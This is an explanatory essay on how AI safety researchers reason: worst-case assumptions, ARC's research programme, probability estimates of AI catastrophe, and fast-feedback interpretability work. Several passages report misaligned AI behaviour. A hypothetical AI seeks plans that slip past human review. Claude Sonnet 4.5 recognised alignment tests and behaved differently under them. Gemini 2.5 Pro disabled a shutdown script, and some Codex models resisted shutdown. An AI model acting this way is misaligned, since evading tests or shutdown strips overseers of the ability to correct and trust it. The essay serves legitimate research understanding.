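In 2021, the researcher Buck Shlegeris distinguished six reasons people in AI safety assume the worst, and argued that they often confuse these reasons. The distinction matters most when someone objects that a scenario is far-fetched, because the right reply depends on the reason for assuming it.

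Sometimes an opponent is optimising against you. If ten clever people check a misaligned AI's plans for hidden dangers, the AI will probably find a dangerous plan that they miss. If someone objected that very few plans are like this, Shlegeris would agree, but reply that the AI is searching for exactly those plans. The objector would then have to show that nothing is searching for them, that they do not exist, or that they are too hard for the AI to find. One reader gave the ordinary users of a program as an example of an optimiser that is not hostile, since they often stumble on its flaws while trying to get what they want.

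A bad outcome can also be likely without an opponent, if most of the possible outcomes are bad. Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued that training has more ways to produce a deceptive AI than a robustly aligned one. Someone who believes this should dispute the objection that the scenario is far-fetched by arguing about what share of the possible outcomes is bad.

The cryptographer's reason for assuming the worst is that a solution for the hard case also covers easier ones. For example, some researchers design training methods as if they will have no tools for understanding a model's inner workings, although they expect to have some. They can agree that this scenario is surprisingly bad and still defend assuming it, because a solution to it is likely to work whatever the facts turn out to be. This defense fails if somebody shows that the assumption makes the problem impossible. The builder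 and breaker game depends mainly on the cryptographer's reason.

Researchers may also focus on bad scenarios because their effort counts most there. Suppose the probability of success, p, follows the logistic curve that Yudkowsky's character Coral described, with x as the amount of progress relative to the difficulty of the problem. The slope of the curve is:

dp/dx = p(1 − p)

The gain from a little more progress is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%, so the same work does about 25 times as much good when success is a toss-up as when its probability is 1% or 99%. Work that helps only in a toss-up world can therefore be the better choice even if that world is unlikely. If there is a 5% chance that success is a toss-up and a 95% chance that it is 99% assured, the expected gain is proportional to 0.05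 × 0.25 = 0.0125 for work that helps only in the toss-up world and 0.95 × 0.0099 = 0.0094 for work that helps only in the safer world.

Someone who reasons this way can agree that the scenario is unlikely and still work on it, because they think they can do the most good there. Christiano, for example, guesses in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and he is working on a backup plan for that case. But by the same reasoning, people who expect disaster should concentrate on worlds that are better than they expect, so the argument supports pessimistic assumptions only for people who are fairly optimistic.

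Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, pointed out that the formula omits some important factors. If everyone else is already working on worlds where disaster is about 50% likely, the next researcher should probably work on a neglected one, even if disaster is 90% likely there. It may also be easier to make progress in worlds where the danger is low. Another reader added that the formula also leaves out how much worse some failures are than others.

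Many small risks can add up. Shlegeris does not think a terrorist is likely to join the team that labels an AI's training data and poison the data, but he thinks there are probably a hundred equally plausible scenarios. If each has an independent 0.5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. Preventing only one would reduce that chance by just 0.3 percentage points. So it is worth some people's time to prevent all of them, even though this particular scenario probably won't happen.

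The 39% figure assumes that the failures are independent. If they tended to happen together, the chance of at least one would be lower, possibly as low as 0.5%. In Coral's example of seven hidden keys, shared causes instead increase the danger, because the attacker needs every key. A reader who had worked at a mortgage startup gave a real example of small risks adding up. The company relied on a dozen outside services that each worked at least 95% of the time, and its app was often down. If the failures were independent and each service worked exactly 95% of the time, all twelve would be working at once only 54% of the time.

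The last reason, which Ryan Greenblatt suggested, is that people plan too optimistically. Shlegeris did not say how to answer the objector here, but a natural reply is to show how often similar plans have gone wrong in ways the planners would have called far-fetched. This reason is weaker than the others because it only justifies correcting for the usual amount of over-optimism, which may be a much smaller correction than assuming the worst.

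### Expecting bad outcomes and choosing to work on them

Mary Phuong, who gave Shlegeris suggestions on his list, proposed reducing it to the questions of when to believe that things will go badly and when to focus on worlds where they do. Facing an opponent, or a set of mostly bad options, is a reason to expect a bad outcome. Researchers who want a general solution, or want their work to make the biggest difference, have a reason to work on bad outcomes even if they don't expect them. Small risks involve both questions, because a researcher who guards against a terrorist need not expect one, but should expect a fair chance that at least one of the small risks will happen.

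Researchers who keep these questions apart can tell which evidence should change their minds. If experiments showed that training rarely produces deceptive models, a researcher who worked on deception because they expected it should become less worried, while one who wanted a general solution could carry on, although they might wonder whether the extra generality was still worth the effort.

Shlegeris wrote his list because he had just caught himself making a related mistake, which was to reason about the training process as if it were an opponent. A misaligned AI will look for a way past the safeguards, so blocking only some of its routes does little good. But training is not a deliberate search for a misaligned AI. If some rare misaligned models could pass every test and later kill everyone, the risk depends on how common they are, not on whether any exist.

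Suppose an AI has a thousand possible plans, one of which would cause a disaster but pass review. If the AI is trying to cause a disaster and can search all of its plans, it will choose that one. But if one in a thousand of the models that training might produce is dangerous, a single training run has only a 0.1% chance of producing a dangerous model. Quintin Pope made a similar point in 2023 when he denied that the training process is an adversary.

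One reader described a case in which dangerous models would be a serious problem even if they were rare. If developers keep training new models and only a disaster will stop them, they will eventually produce a dangerous one. If each training run has an independent 0.1% chance of producing one, the chance of getting at least one in a thousand runs is about 63%.

### Is the worst case too hard?

Steinhardt objected mainly that most worst-case assumptions make the problem impossible. He was not against all of them, and had written his doctoral thesis on the subject, but he thought researchers had to choose them carefully. He was also more optimistic that many assumptions based on experiments would still hold as AI became more capable. His example was a project at Redwood Research, Shlegeris's organisation, to make language models robust against adversaries. Steinhardt expected that full robustness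 was impossible with the techniques of the time, and that even a fairly restricted adversary would defeat a model that also had to stay accurate. He still liked the project because he thought the researchers would learn interesting things from trying.

Another participant had argued that the worst case is often much simpler to think about than realistic cases, and that mathematicians usually find it easier to prove theorems about. Steinhardt replied that the worst case in machine learning is usually impossible to solve because of the "no free lunch" theorem. Roughly, no learning method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem. Whatever a method predicts about cases it has not seen, there is some possible world where the prediction is wrong. Researchers can assume the worst about one part of a problem, but they then have to decide which part.

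One participant replied that this depends on the goal. Nobody can guarantee good predictions in the worst case, but some methods guarantee low regret, which means doing almost as well as the best of a given set of strategies would have done in hindsight. The participant hoped that building a robot that does not deliberately murder you would be a similarly sensible goal. Another participant thought that the theorem made the worst case too easy, because if every method does badly in the worst case, even a brute-force search is as good as any other.

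Steinhardt answered that people need an acceptable solution, and the best one available in the worst case may still be terrible. He added that a solution which is acceptable in the worst case is also acceptable on average. If f(θ, x) is how well solution θ does in situation x, then for any θ:

minₓ f(θ, x) ≤ Eₓ[f(θ, x)]

The left side is the solution's worst score and the right side is its average score. An average cannot be lower than the lowest number in it, so if the worst score is good enough, the average must be too. The reverse is not true. For example, two safety methods might be tested in three equally likely situations, where a score of 5 or more is acceptable. The first scores 6, 6 and 7, and the second scores 2, 10 and 10. Both averages are acceptable, and the second method's is higher (7.3 against 6.3), but only the first method is acceptable in the worst case. The first method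 is clearly better if a score of 2 means everyone dies, but probably not if it means a few days of delay.

A solution that is acceptable in the worst case is more valuable than one that works on average, but it is harder to find and may not exist. Christiano's method partly allows for this, because he can add an assumption when the worst case looks hopeless. One of his readers complained that alignment researchers are much too reluctant to add assumptions.

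### ARC's programme in 2025 and 2026

ARC has since had to decide how far to keep assuming the worst case. In 2025 it turned to a more specific goal, which *Competing with sampling* (Alignment Research Center, 2025) explains. Its researchers want to estimate how often a neural network will do something catastrophic, then train the network to make that estimate as small as possible. Testing random inputs is too slow if catastrophes are rare. But if researchers knew that a catastrophe required three independent events, each with a chance of one in a million, they could estimate each event's probability separately, using about three million tests in total, and multiply the results to get 10⁻¹⁸. Without this knowledge they would need about 10¹⁸ tests.

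The programme's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every network has a reasonably short explanation of its structure that would let an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random testing does in the same time. The algorithm would have to do this without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. The explanation might still be as long as the network itself and just as incomprehensible to people.

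*Heuristic explanations*, an entry in an outside review of safety research, lists the programme's target as the worst case, and the conjecture covers every possible network. The results are more modest. One of the best is an algorithm that beats random testing on average for simple networks with random weights, according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC has also launched a public contest to improve on its algorithms for random networks.

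Trained networks are not random, so ARC hopes to treat each one as a typical member of some narrower class, which would turn a worst-case problem into an average-case one. The same researcher admits that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this. ARC also faces an obstacle of the kind Steinhardt warned about. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. Studying the finished weights of a network scrambled this way would be hopeless, so ARC plans to watch the network during training and record its structure as it forms. In effect, ARC has given up one worst-case assumption, that researchers see only the finished network, to keep the problem solvable.

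Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. His 2021 odds were for a different goal with no deadline, so the two estimates are not directly comparable. He is fairly confident that networks have explanations, but thinks there is a less than 50% chance that finding one is not much harder than training the network. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks ARC may well find out within 6 to 12 months. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might reduce a 20% risk of an AI takeover to 19.6%, and considers this an exceptional opportunity. He also thinks he underrated scientific understanding in 2016, and that it should now make up the large majority of alignment work, with a small share going to fundamentally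 new methods like ARC's.

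## The view that risk estimates should be stated, scored and revised

Christiano puts numbers even on his own programme's chances of success, and supporters of scored forecasting want every safety researcher to do the same. Their approach owes most to Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent 20 years studying how well people forecast world events. Tetlock is now chief scientist of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which asks panels of experts and skilled forecasters about AI, biological weapons and nuclear risk, according to *About FRI*.

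### Numbers instead of words

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies reported that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". A State Department official later asked Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65%, which startled the official because he had assumed a much lower figure (Wharton, *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts*). Ten years later, the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs about a 30% chance of success. But they told President Kennedy only that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean that the odds were good (Friedman, *Value of Precision*).

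Vague words also let analysts avoid being proved wrong. An analyst who writes "a fair chance" can claim to have been right whether the plan succeeds or fails. A single event cannot prove a forecast of "30%" wrong either, but after a hundred such forecasts anyone can check whether about 30 came true.

Forecasters in Tetlock's tradition state a probability, usually starting from the record of similar cases, then revise it as news arrives and score their forecasts for accuracy. Most of their revisions are small, because most news is only slightly more likely if the event is coming than if it is not. Suppose a forecaster gives a war a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. If a troop movement is 1.5 times as likely before a war as in peacetime, seeing one raises the odds to 1.5 to 4 and the probability to about 27%.

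Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, gives a real example in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). On 15 December 2021, the combined forecast of the site's users was a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. It was 45% on 28 January and jumped to 70% overnight on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February. The three forecasts have Brier scores of 0.44, 0.30 and 0.09. The first two are worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%, but one question is not enough to judge whether 34% was a bad forecast in December.

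FRI has started keeping a record of this kind for AI. Its *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people selected for their accurate forecasts) and members of the public, who answer new questions every few months. Readers found an error in how FRI had reported one of the questions, and FRI corrected it. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that in the survey of May and June 2026, experts and superforecasters thought a major harmful event driven by AI was more likely than not by 2050.

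### Which past cases does AI resemble?

Taking the outside view means starting from the record of similar cases, while an inside-view estimate is based on the details of the case at hand. A team planning a new safety test might list the tasks and conclude that the test will take three months. If the team's last ten tests took six months on average, the outside-view estimate is six, even though nobody can say which task will cause the delay.

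The outside view requires a reference class, the set of past cases that the forecaster treats as similar. Even an unusual event may belong to several reference classes. No country had left the eurozone by 2015, but Tetlock pointed out that a Greek exit could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion.

People disagree much more about AI. Hickman asks whether its arrival will be more like that of search engines, which saved people time, or nuclear weapons, which required a global response. Others have compared it to the industrial revolution, accidents that killed many people, and the extinction of animal species. Some compare humans who build a more intelligent agent to chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on humans. Joseph Carlsmith finds this comparison suggestive but notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice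 and never controlled their fate, and that chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people will design AI systems.

A forecaster could combine several classes, but the answer would depend mostly on their weights. Suppose one class implies a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and another implies 50%. The combined estimate is 5.1% if the first class gets 90% of the weight, but 0.6% if it gets 99%. The forecaster cannot get these weights from the record of past cases, and so has to take an inside view of what AI is like.

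### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known inside-view estimate comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which Carlsmith (2021) wrote for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, and that make plans and understand how power would help them. He estimates how likely such systems are to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, which is roughly a drastic reduction in the value of the futures open to humanity.

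Carlsmith splits the argument into six premises and gives each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the chance that all six are true:

P(1 to 6) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1–2) × … × P(6 | 1–5)

In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked a group of superforecasters to review the report and give their own figures, which Carlsmith published.

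| Premise | Carlsmith | Carlsmith's running product | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 25% |
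| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% |

Carlsmith had trouble with the third premise. He expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power, but thought it might be much easier to build one that would avoid seeking it in the situations it actually met. He also expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems, unless the systems were actively deceiving people. He gave the fourth premise a 35% chance of being false, partly because he expected smaller failures to serve as warnings.

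The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much more optimistic about the rest. Their overall estimate was 1%. Multiplying their estimates for the six premises gives only about 0.2%, because a group's combined answers to separate questions need not multiply to its combined answer to the whole. Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards their view, because their written arguments had not persuaded him and he was unsure how far to trust them on long-term questions.

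He did not trust his own figures much either. With the lowest and highest values he found reasonable for each premise, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. But because he had stated the premises separately, his critics could say which ones they rejected.

### The multiple stage fallacy

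Yudkowsky thinks this way of estimating is unreliable. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, for a combined chance of about 1.6%. When Yudkowsky wrote *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* in 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that Trump would pass the other two, but the probability on prediction markets was 74%.

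According to Yudkowsky, people who estimate an event's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its stages tend to make three mistakes. They forget that each probability should assume the earlier stages succeeded, they overlook other routes to the same outcome, and they avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%. Someone who never assigns a stage more than 80% will give any ten-stage event at most an 11% chance, even if it is nearly certain.

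Linked stages can make the error very large. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a candidate is a far better campaigner than anyone realises. A strong campaigner passes each of six stages with probability 95%, and a weak one with probability 5%. Each stage considered alone has a 50% chance, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6%. But the candidate's real chance of passing all six is:

0.5 × 0.95⁶ + 0.5 × 0.05⁶ ≈ 37%

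The forecaster can still get the right answer by multiplying, but has to use 50% for the first stage, about 90% for the second and about 95% for each of the others. Those figures may seem overconfident before the race, because it is hard to imagine how much a surprising early win would change the forecast.

Nate Soares suspected that Carlsmith had made this mistake. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he wrote that people who try to sound reasonably uncertain about each of n premises will end up with a total probability near 1 in 2ⁿ. This is about 1.6% for six premises and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. Carlsmith had also tried a three-premise version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and got about 5% again. Soares gave the same three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of 77%. His total for all six premises was lower,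 at 69%.

Soares also showed how the same method could make survival look unlikely. Suppose humanity will survive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy and researchers take it seriously. Someone might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* similarly argues that the report should focus on how people might reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than on how they might avoid one.

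Carlsmith answered that survival does not strictly require all three of Soares's conditions. Some arguments do need many things to be true, such as an argument that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. He thought the skill was to divide an argument where its real uncertainties are. If Trump's chances depend mainly on whether he is a good campaigner, that should be one of the premises.

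People can also make the opposite mistake, as the title of *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* suggests. Someone who treats many routes to disaster as independent will overstate the danger if those routes share a cause, as the small risks on Shlegeris's list might.

Leaving the steps out does not remove these problems. Yudkowsky's other example of the fallacy was the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that doctors would ever revive a person frozen after death. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional, and that people who estimate a large, uncertain thing all at once have little to go on. Listing the steps makes them think about each one and notice inconsistencies. Businesses often estimate how many website visitors will become customers by estimating the share who get through each step, and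 Kaufman says this works much better than guessing the total. Carlsmith's steps help people find where they disagree, but the product of their probabilities deserves much less trust than a sales estimate, because businesses can measure the share of visitors who get through each step and nobody can measure how often misaligned AI systems disempower humanity.

### Predictable updating

Carlsmith soon decided, for a different reason, that his 5% was too low. He had given the necessary AI systems a 65% chance of arriving by 2070, so his 5% implied only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if they did (0.05 / 0.65). But he expected to be much more frightened than that if he ever faced machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion. In a 2023 essay, "Predictable updating about AI risk", he argued that people who expect to feel such alarm later should be more worried now.

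He gave an example about GPT-6, a model that did not yet exist. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart". If it is, you will put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and if not, at 10%. Your estimate today should be the average of these, weighted by how likely each is:

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

But while GPT-6 is still an abstraction, you may guess that seeing a scary smart model would raise your estimate only to 20%. Your current estimate is then 18%. You might agree that, if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, you will sell someone a ticket for $30 that pays $100 in a catastrophe. You expect the ticket to be worth $20 in that case, but when the time comes you will think it is worth $50.

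People can still reasonably predict, in some cases, which way they will change their minds. Carlsmith imagines a boat on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. One in ten such waterfalls would kill the passengers, so their chance of dying is 8%. A mile downstream, they will see a sign if there is no waterfall. They should expect, with 80% confidence, to see no sign and become slightly more worried, because their chance of dying will then be 10%. There is a 20% chance that they will see the sign and their risk will fall to zero, so their average risk is still 8%.

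The same reasoning limits how much more worried people can expect to become. If your current estimate is p, there should be at most a 1/x chance that it will ever be x times as high. For example, if your estimate is 1% and you think there is a 60% chance it will later be 2%, your average future estimate is at least 1.2%, so your estimate now should not be 1%. Someone waiting for a convincing paper in *Nature* before taking the risk seriously should work out how likely such a paper is and how much it would change their mind. The limit also applies to pessimists. A person who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should think there is at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

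This assumes that the later fear would be reasonable. People who are afraid of flying know that they will expect a crash once they are on the plane, but they should not raise their estimate beforehand. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self, who will have seen more evidence. But he had written in his report that most of the people he discussed AI with were worried about it, and that this probably biased him. If his later alarm comes from the people around him rather than from evidence, he should not raise his estimate now.

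### Do these probabilities have any basis?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should ignore such estimates. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would take the number seriously without evidence. They think people have forgotten to ask for evidence when the estimate is about AI.

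A forecaster might base an estimate on past cases, as a car insurer does. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the choice of these cases, called the reference class, is always partly a matter of judgement, but for insurers it may change the estimate by only about 20%. They think neither the industrial revolution nor the extinction of animals is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

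A tested theory could replace past cases as the basis for a risk estimate. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact that threatened humanity, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can calculate from them how often large ones occur. They can also use physics to estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. There is no comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop.

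Forecasters can still point to their record as a reason to trust them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that being good at predicting elections would not make someone's predictions about aliens credible. They also note that the risk estimates of some experts and superforecasters in FRI's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament differed by a factor of at least 100.

Ordinary scores also do little to penalize people who exaggerate tiny risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. They calculate that if the two forecast different events, it would take about a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to reliably show which is better. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out and about 80,000 would be enough, or about 800 if every true probability was below 1%. But nobody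 has 800 questions about comparable catastrophes, so it would still be difficult to tell which forecaster is better.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most risk estimates are too high, because people who believe AI could change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about catastrophes are more likely to take up forecasting. A few elections would expose a similar bias in election forecasters, but forecasts of AI catastrophe can't be checked against a comparable record of outcomes.

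Narayanan and Kapoor object to using estimates of existential risk in public policy, but not to researchers or companies making them. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation they could reasonably accept, and that a guess does not provide one. They prefer forecasts of AI's performance on realistic tasks or its effects on jobs, where forecasters can build up a record. For existential risk, they recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the danger were negligible.

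### Decisions without stated odds

Hickman replied that everyone makes forecasts about AI, including people who call the risk negligible, and that words like "negligible" hide how large they think the risk is. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and Hickman asked by how much.

Decisions can imply a probability even when nobody states one. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and would certainly prevent a disaster that would otherwise do $1 trillion of damage. If p is the chance of the disaster, the rule is worth its cost when:

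p × $1 trillion > $10 billion

This is true if p is more than 1%. A government that rejects the rule because it costs too much is acting as if the chance is lower than that, whether or not it has made an estimate.

The reply is weaker against a government that rejects the rule because it doesn't trust the evidence. Such a government isn't betting that the evidence is wrong, just as a judge who refuses to hear a rumour about a defendant isn't betting that the rumour is false. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that people who want to restrict others' freedom must justify their estimates, but that opponents of the restrictions don't have the same duty. One of their readers agreed that policies should be helpful if the risk is negligible, but asked whether they shouldn't also be helpful if it is high. Some policies may meet both standards. When a policy doesn't, as with a burdensome ban on releasing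 powerful models openly, the government has to decide which error would be worse, and it is hard to see how it could do so without some idea of the odds.

Stating numbers also lets other people find mistakes. Hickman imagines someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. This person gives such an attack a 1% chance. By Carlsmith's rule, the chance of a thousandfold increase should be at most 0.1%, so the person's current estimate should be at least one in 100,000. Nobody could have noticed the inconsistency if the person had only called the risk negligible.

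In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Andrew Lohn (2026) accepts that experts' guesses may be the best evidence available, but recommends that policymakers also use ways of describing uncertainty that do not require a probability. Even a wide probability range can sometimes settle a decision. Carlsmith's range of 1% to 40% would justify a precaution worth taking at any risk above 0.5%, but not one worth taking only above 20%.

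## The view that experiments with quick feedback are the best discipline

Some safety researchers prefer questions that an experiment can answer within days. They think people's judgement improves fastest when they can often check it against results, so they care a great deal about feedback loops, the cycle from a guess or an experiment to learning whether it was right. By contrast, someone who gives a catastrophe a 5% chance by 2070 may wait decades to learn much about how good that estimate was.

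Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that the company built its research on this view because there are too many possible AI systems, failures and remedies to explore "from the armchair alone". People who try may fixate on problems that never arise and miss large ones that do. For a long time, researchers widely assumed on theoretical grounds that neural networks would get stuck in local minima (settings that no small change improves, although better ones exist), but the networks learned anyway. Adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that a network gets them badly wrong, also surprised researchers.

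Anthropic also wanted to experiment on the most capable models, because some dangers and some safety methods might appear only in those. It admitted that this could speed up the technology it was worried about. For the riskiest experiments, it planned to train tendencies like deception into models too small to do much harm.

Experiments may not reveal the worst dangers in time. Anthropic conceded that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists, since a model that passes every test for deception could be honest or very good at deceiving. The company hoped to tell these apart through mechanistic interpretability, working out from a network's internals how it produces its outputs, and called this "a big, risky bet". It said it would act as if the pessimistic scenario might be true until it had enough evidence to the contrary, so even its empirical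 approach includes something like a worst-case assumption.

### Nanda's three mindsets

Neel Nanda leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In April 2025 he described three mindsets that researchers need throughout a project: truth-seeking, prioritisation and moving fast. He presented them as ideals and said he was far from reaching any of them.

Truth-seeking is hard because many research insights are false by default. Nanda estimates that at least half of papers are basically useless because their authors were not sceptical enough. He often sees a simple, boring explanation that the authors never tested. For example, if a model seems to lie more under pressure, the prompts that applied pressure may also have been longer, and the model may make more mistakes on long prompts. His estimate is an experienced reader's impression, and he offers no count to support it.

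Researchers gain little by telling themselves to be more sceptical. Nanda points out that people who aren't sceptical enough don't notice, because their work seems ordinary to them. Researchers therefore need routines that work even when they feel no doubt. They can stop regularly to look for other explanations, and ask a colleague or a language model to suggest more. They can also ask whether each result was more likely under one explanation than another, since a result that their favourite explanation predicted may fit the others just as well.

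Their list of explanations will usually be incomplete. Nanda thinks most of a researcher's probability should normally be on "something I haven't thought of yet". Suppose a researcher gives explanation A a 20% chance, B 10%, and everything else 70%. An experiment then gives a result that had a 60% chance of occurring if A is true, 20% if B is true and, at a guess, 40% otherwise. The probability of A is now:

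(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 29%

A has become six times as likely as B but is still probably false. A researcher who had considered only A and B would have given A a probability of 86%. Nobody can calculate what an unknown explanation predicts, so the 40% is a rough guess, but ignoring unknown explanations is a much worse one.

The right amount of scepticism depends on the stage of the project. Researchers who are still exploring a problem most often go wrong by getting attached to one or two ideas. At this stage they can study a single prompt in depth, and believing something false for a while does little harm, provided they keep trying to refute it. Too much doubt is also a problem, because they have to pursue an unproven idea for a while before they can design a good test of it.

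Nanda wants researchers to use numbers when they test a hypothesis. If they have to rely on case studies, he thinks they should pick them at random, because people easily choose flattering ones without noticing. He makes an exception for claims that something exists, since one real example is enough to prove them. Researchers may also be tempted to tell the story that looks best when they write up their work, so he advises them to publish negative results and discuss the main limitations. He doubts that exaggeration helps even a selfish author, since experienced researchers can usually spot it.

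Prioritising mostly means making time to ask whether there is something better to do. Nanda writes down a goal for the whole project, one for the next few weeks and one for the next few days, and he separates time for deciding what to do from time for doing it. Choosing well also takes research taste, an intuitive sense of which problems and experiments are worthwhile, and he says this taste develops slowly.

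Researchers move fast largely by choosing experiments that give a lot of information for the time they take. A researcher might first try an idea on the smallest model available, or look for the quickest way to find out whether the whole direction is doomed. Suppose one idea in five is good and a full test takes 30 days. Someone who fully tests every idea will find a good one every 150 days on average. If a two-day trial first passes all the good ideas and rejects three-quarters of the bad ones, the average falls to 70 days. Nanda warns that careless haste introduces bugs that waste more time later. He also notes that interpretability has much shorter feedback loops than other kinds of machine learning research, so his advice may be harder to follow elsewhere.

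### A team that changed course

In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had changed direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why the team gave up its goal of reverse-engineering neural networks almost completely.

The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. A neural network represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations, that people cannot read. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, and researchers hope that each entry will stand for a recognisable concept. The team measured how closely a few entries could reproduce the original activations. The scores improved, but nobody knew how good a score had to be before the dictionary was useful. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda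 said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024.

The researchers learned more when they tried to use the dictionaries. They had predicted that a classifier built from dictionary entries would handle unfamiliar data better, but this was mostly false. The dictionaries did help people discover things they had not been looking for, such as internal signs of whether a model knows facts about a particular person or place. But simpler methods did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

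Nanda's team at Google DeepMind takes another example from Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on this model in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. The researchers compared its activations on a pair of prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user, and subtracted the difference while the model ran. The rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did not beat this crude method, although in 2024 Nanda's team would have expected them to help. The subtraction could itself have pushed the model towards misbehaviour and so inflated the 8% figure. The team doubts that this happened but considers it important to check.

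The team now starts from a goal that would matter for future systems, which it calls a North Star, such as stopping models from behaving differently when people test them. It then chooses a proxy task, a measurable task on a present model that tracks progress towards the goal. Here, researchers could take a model that recognises tests and try to suppress the behaviour. A proxy task is good only if success would convince the researchers that they had come closer to the goal, and they have to keep looking for ways it could mislead them. For example, a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" might get an excellent score but miss every lie the model doesn't announce.

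Team members can still follow their curiosity, but they aim to find out within about two weeks whether a direction is working. By the end of the period they set, they should have found an objective check, which may be as simple as predicting what a change to the model will do. If they haven't, they should usually move on, and the team recommends at most one extension of fixed length.

They also try simple methods first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that was due to shut it down before it finished. The team read the model's written reasoning and guessed that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it clearly that shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they did not need to examine its internals. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the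 clearer instruction, so confusion may not explain every case.

The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people work full-time on this kind of interpretability. Not all of them want constant measurement. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the work on Sonnet 4.5, finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful along the way. One project he supervised ran for a month or two without a clear goal before it produced anything interesting.

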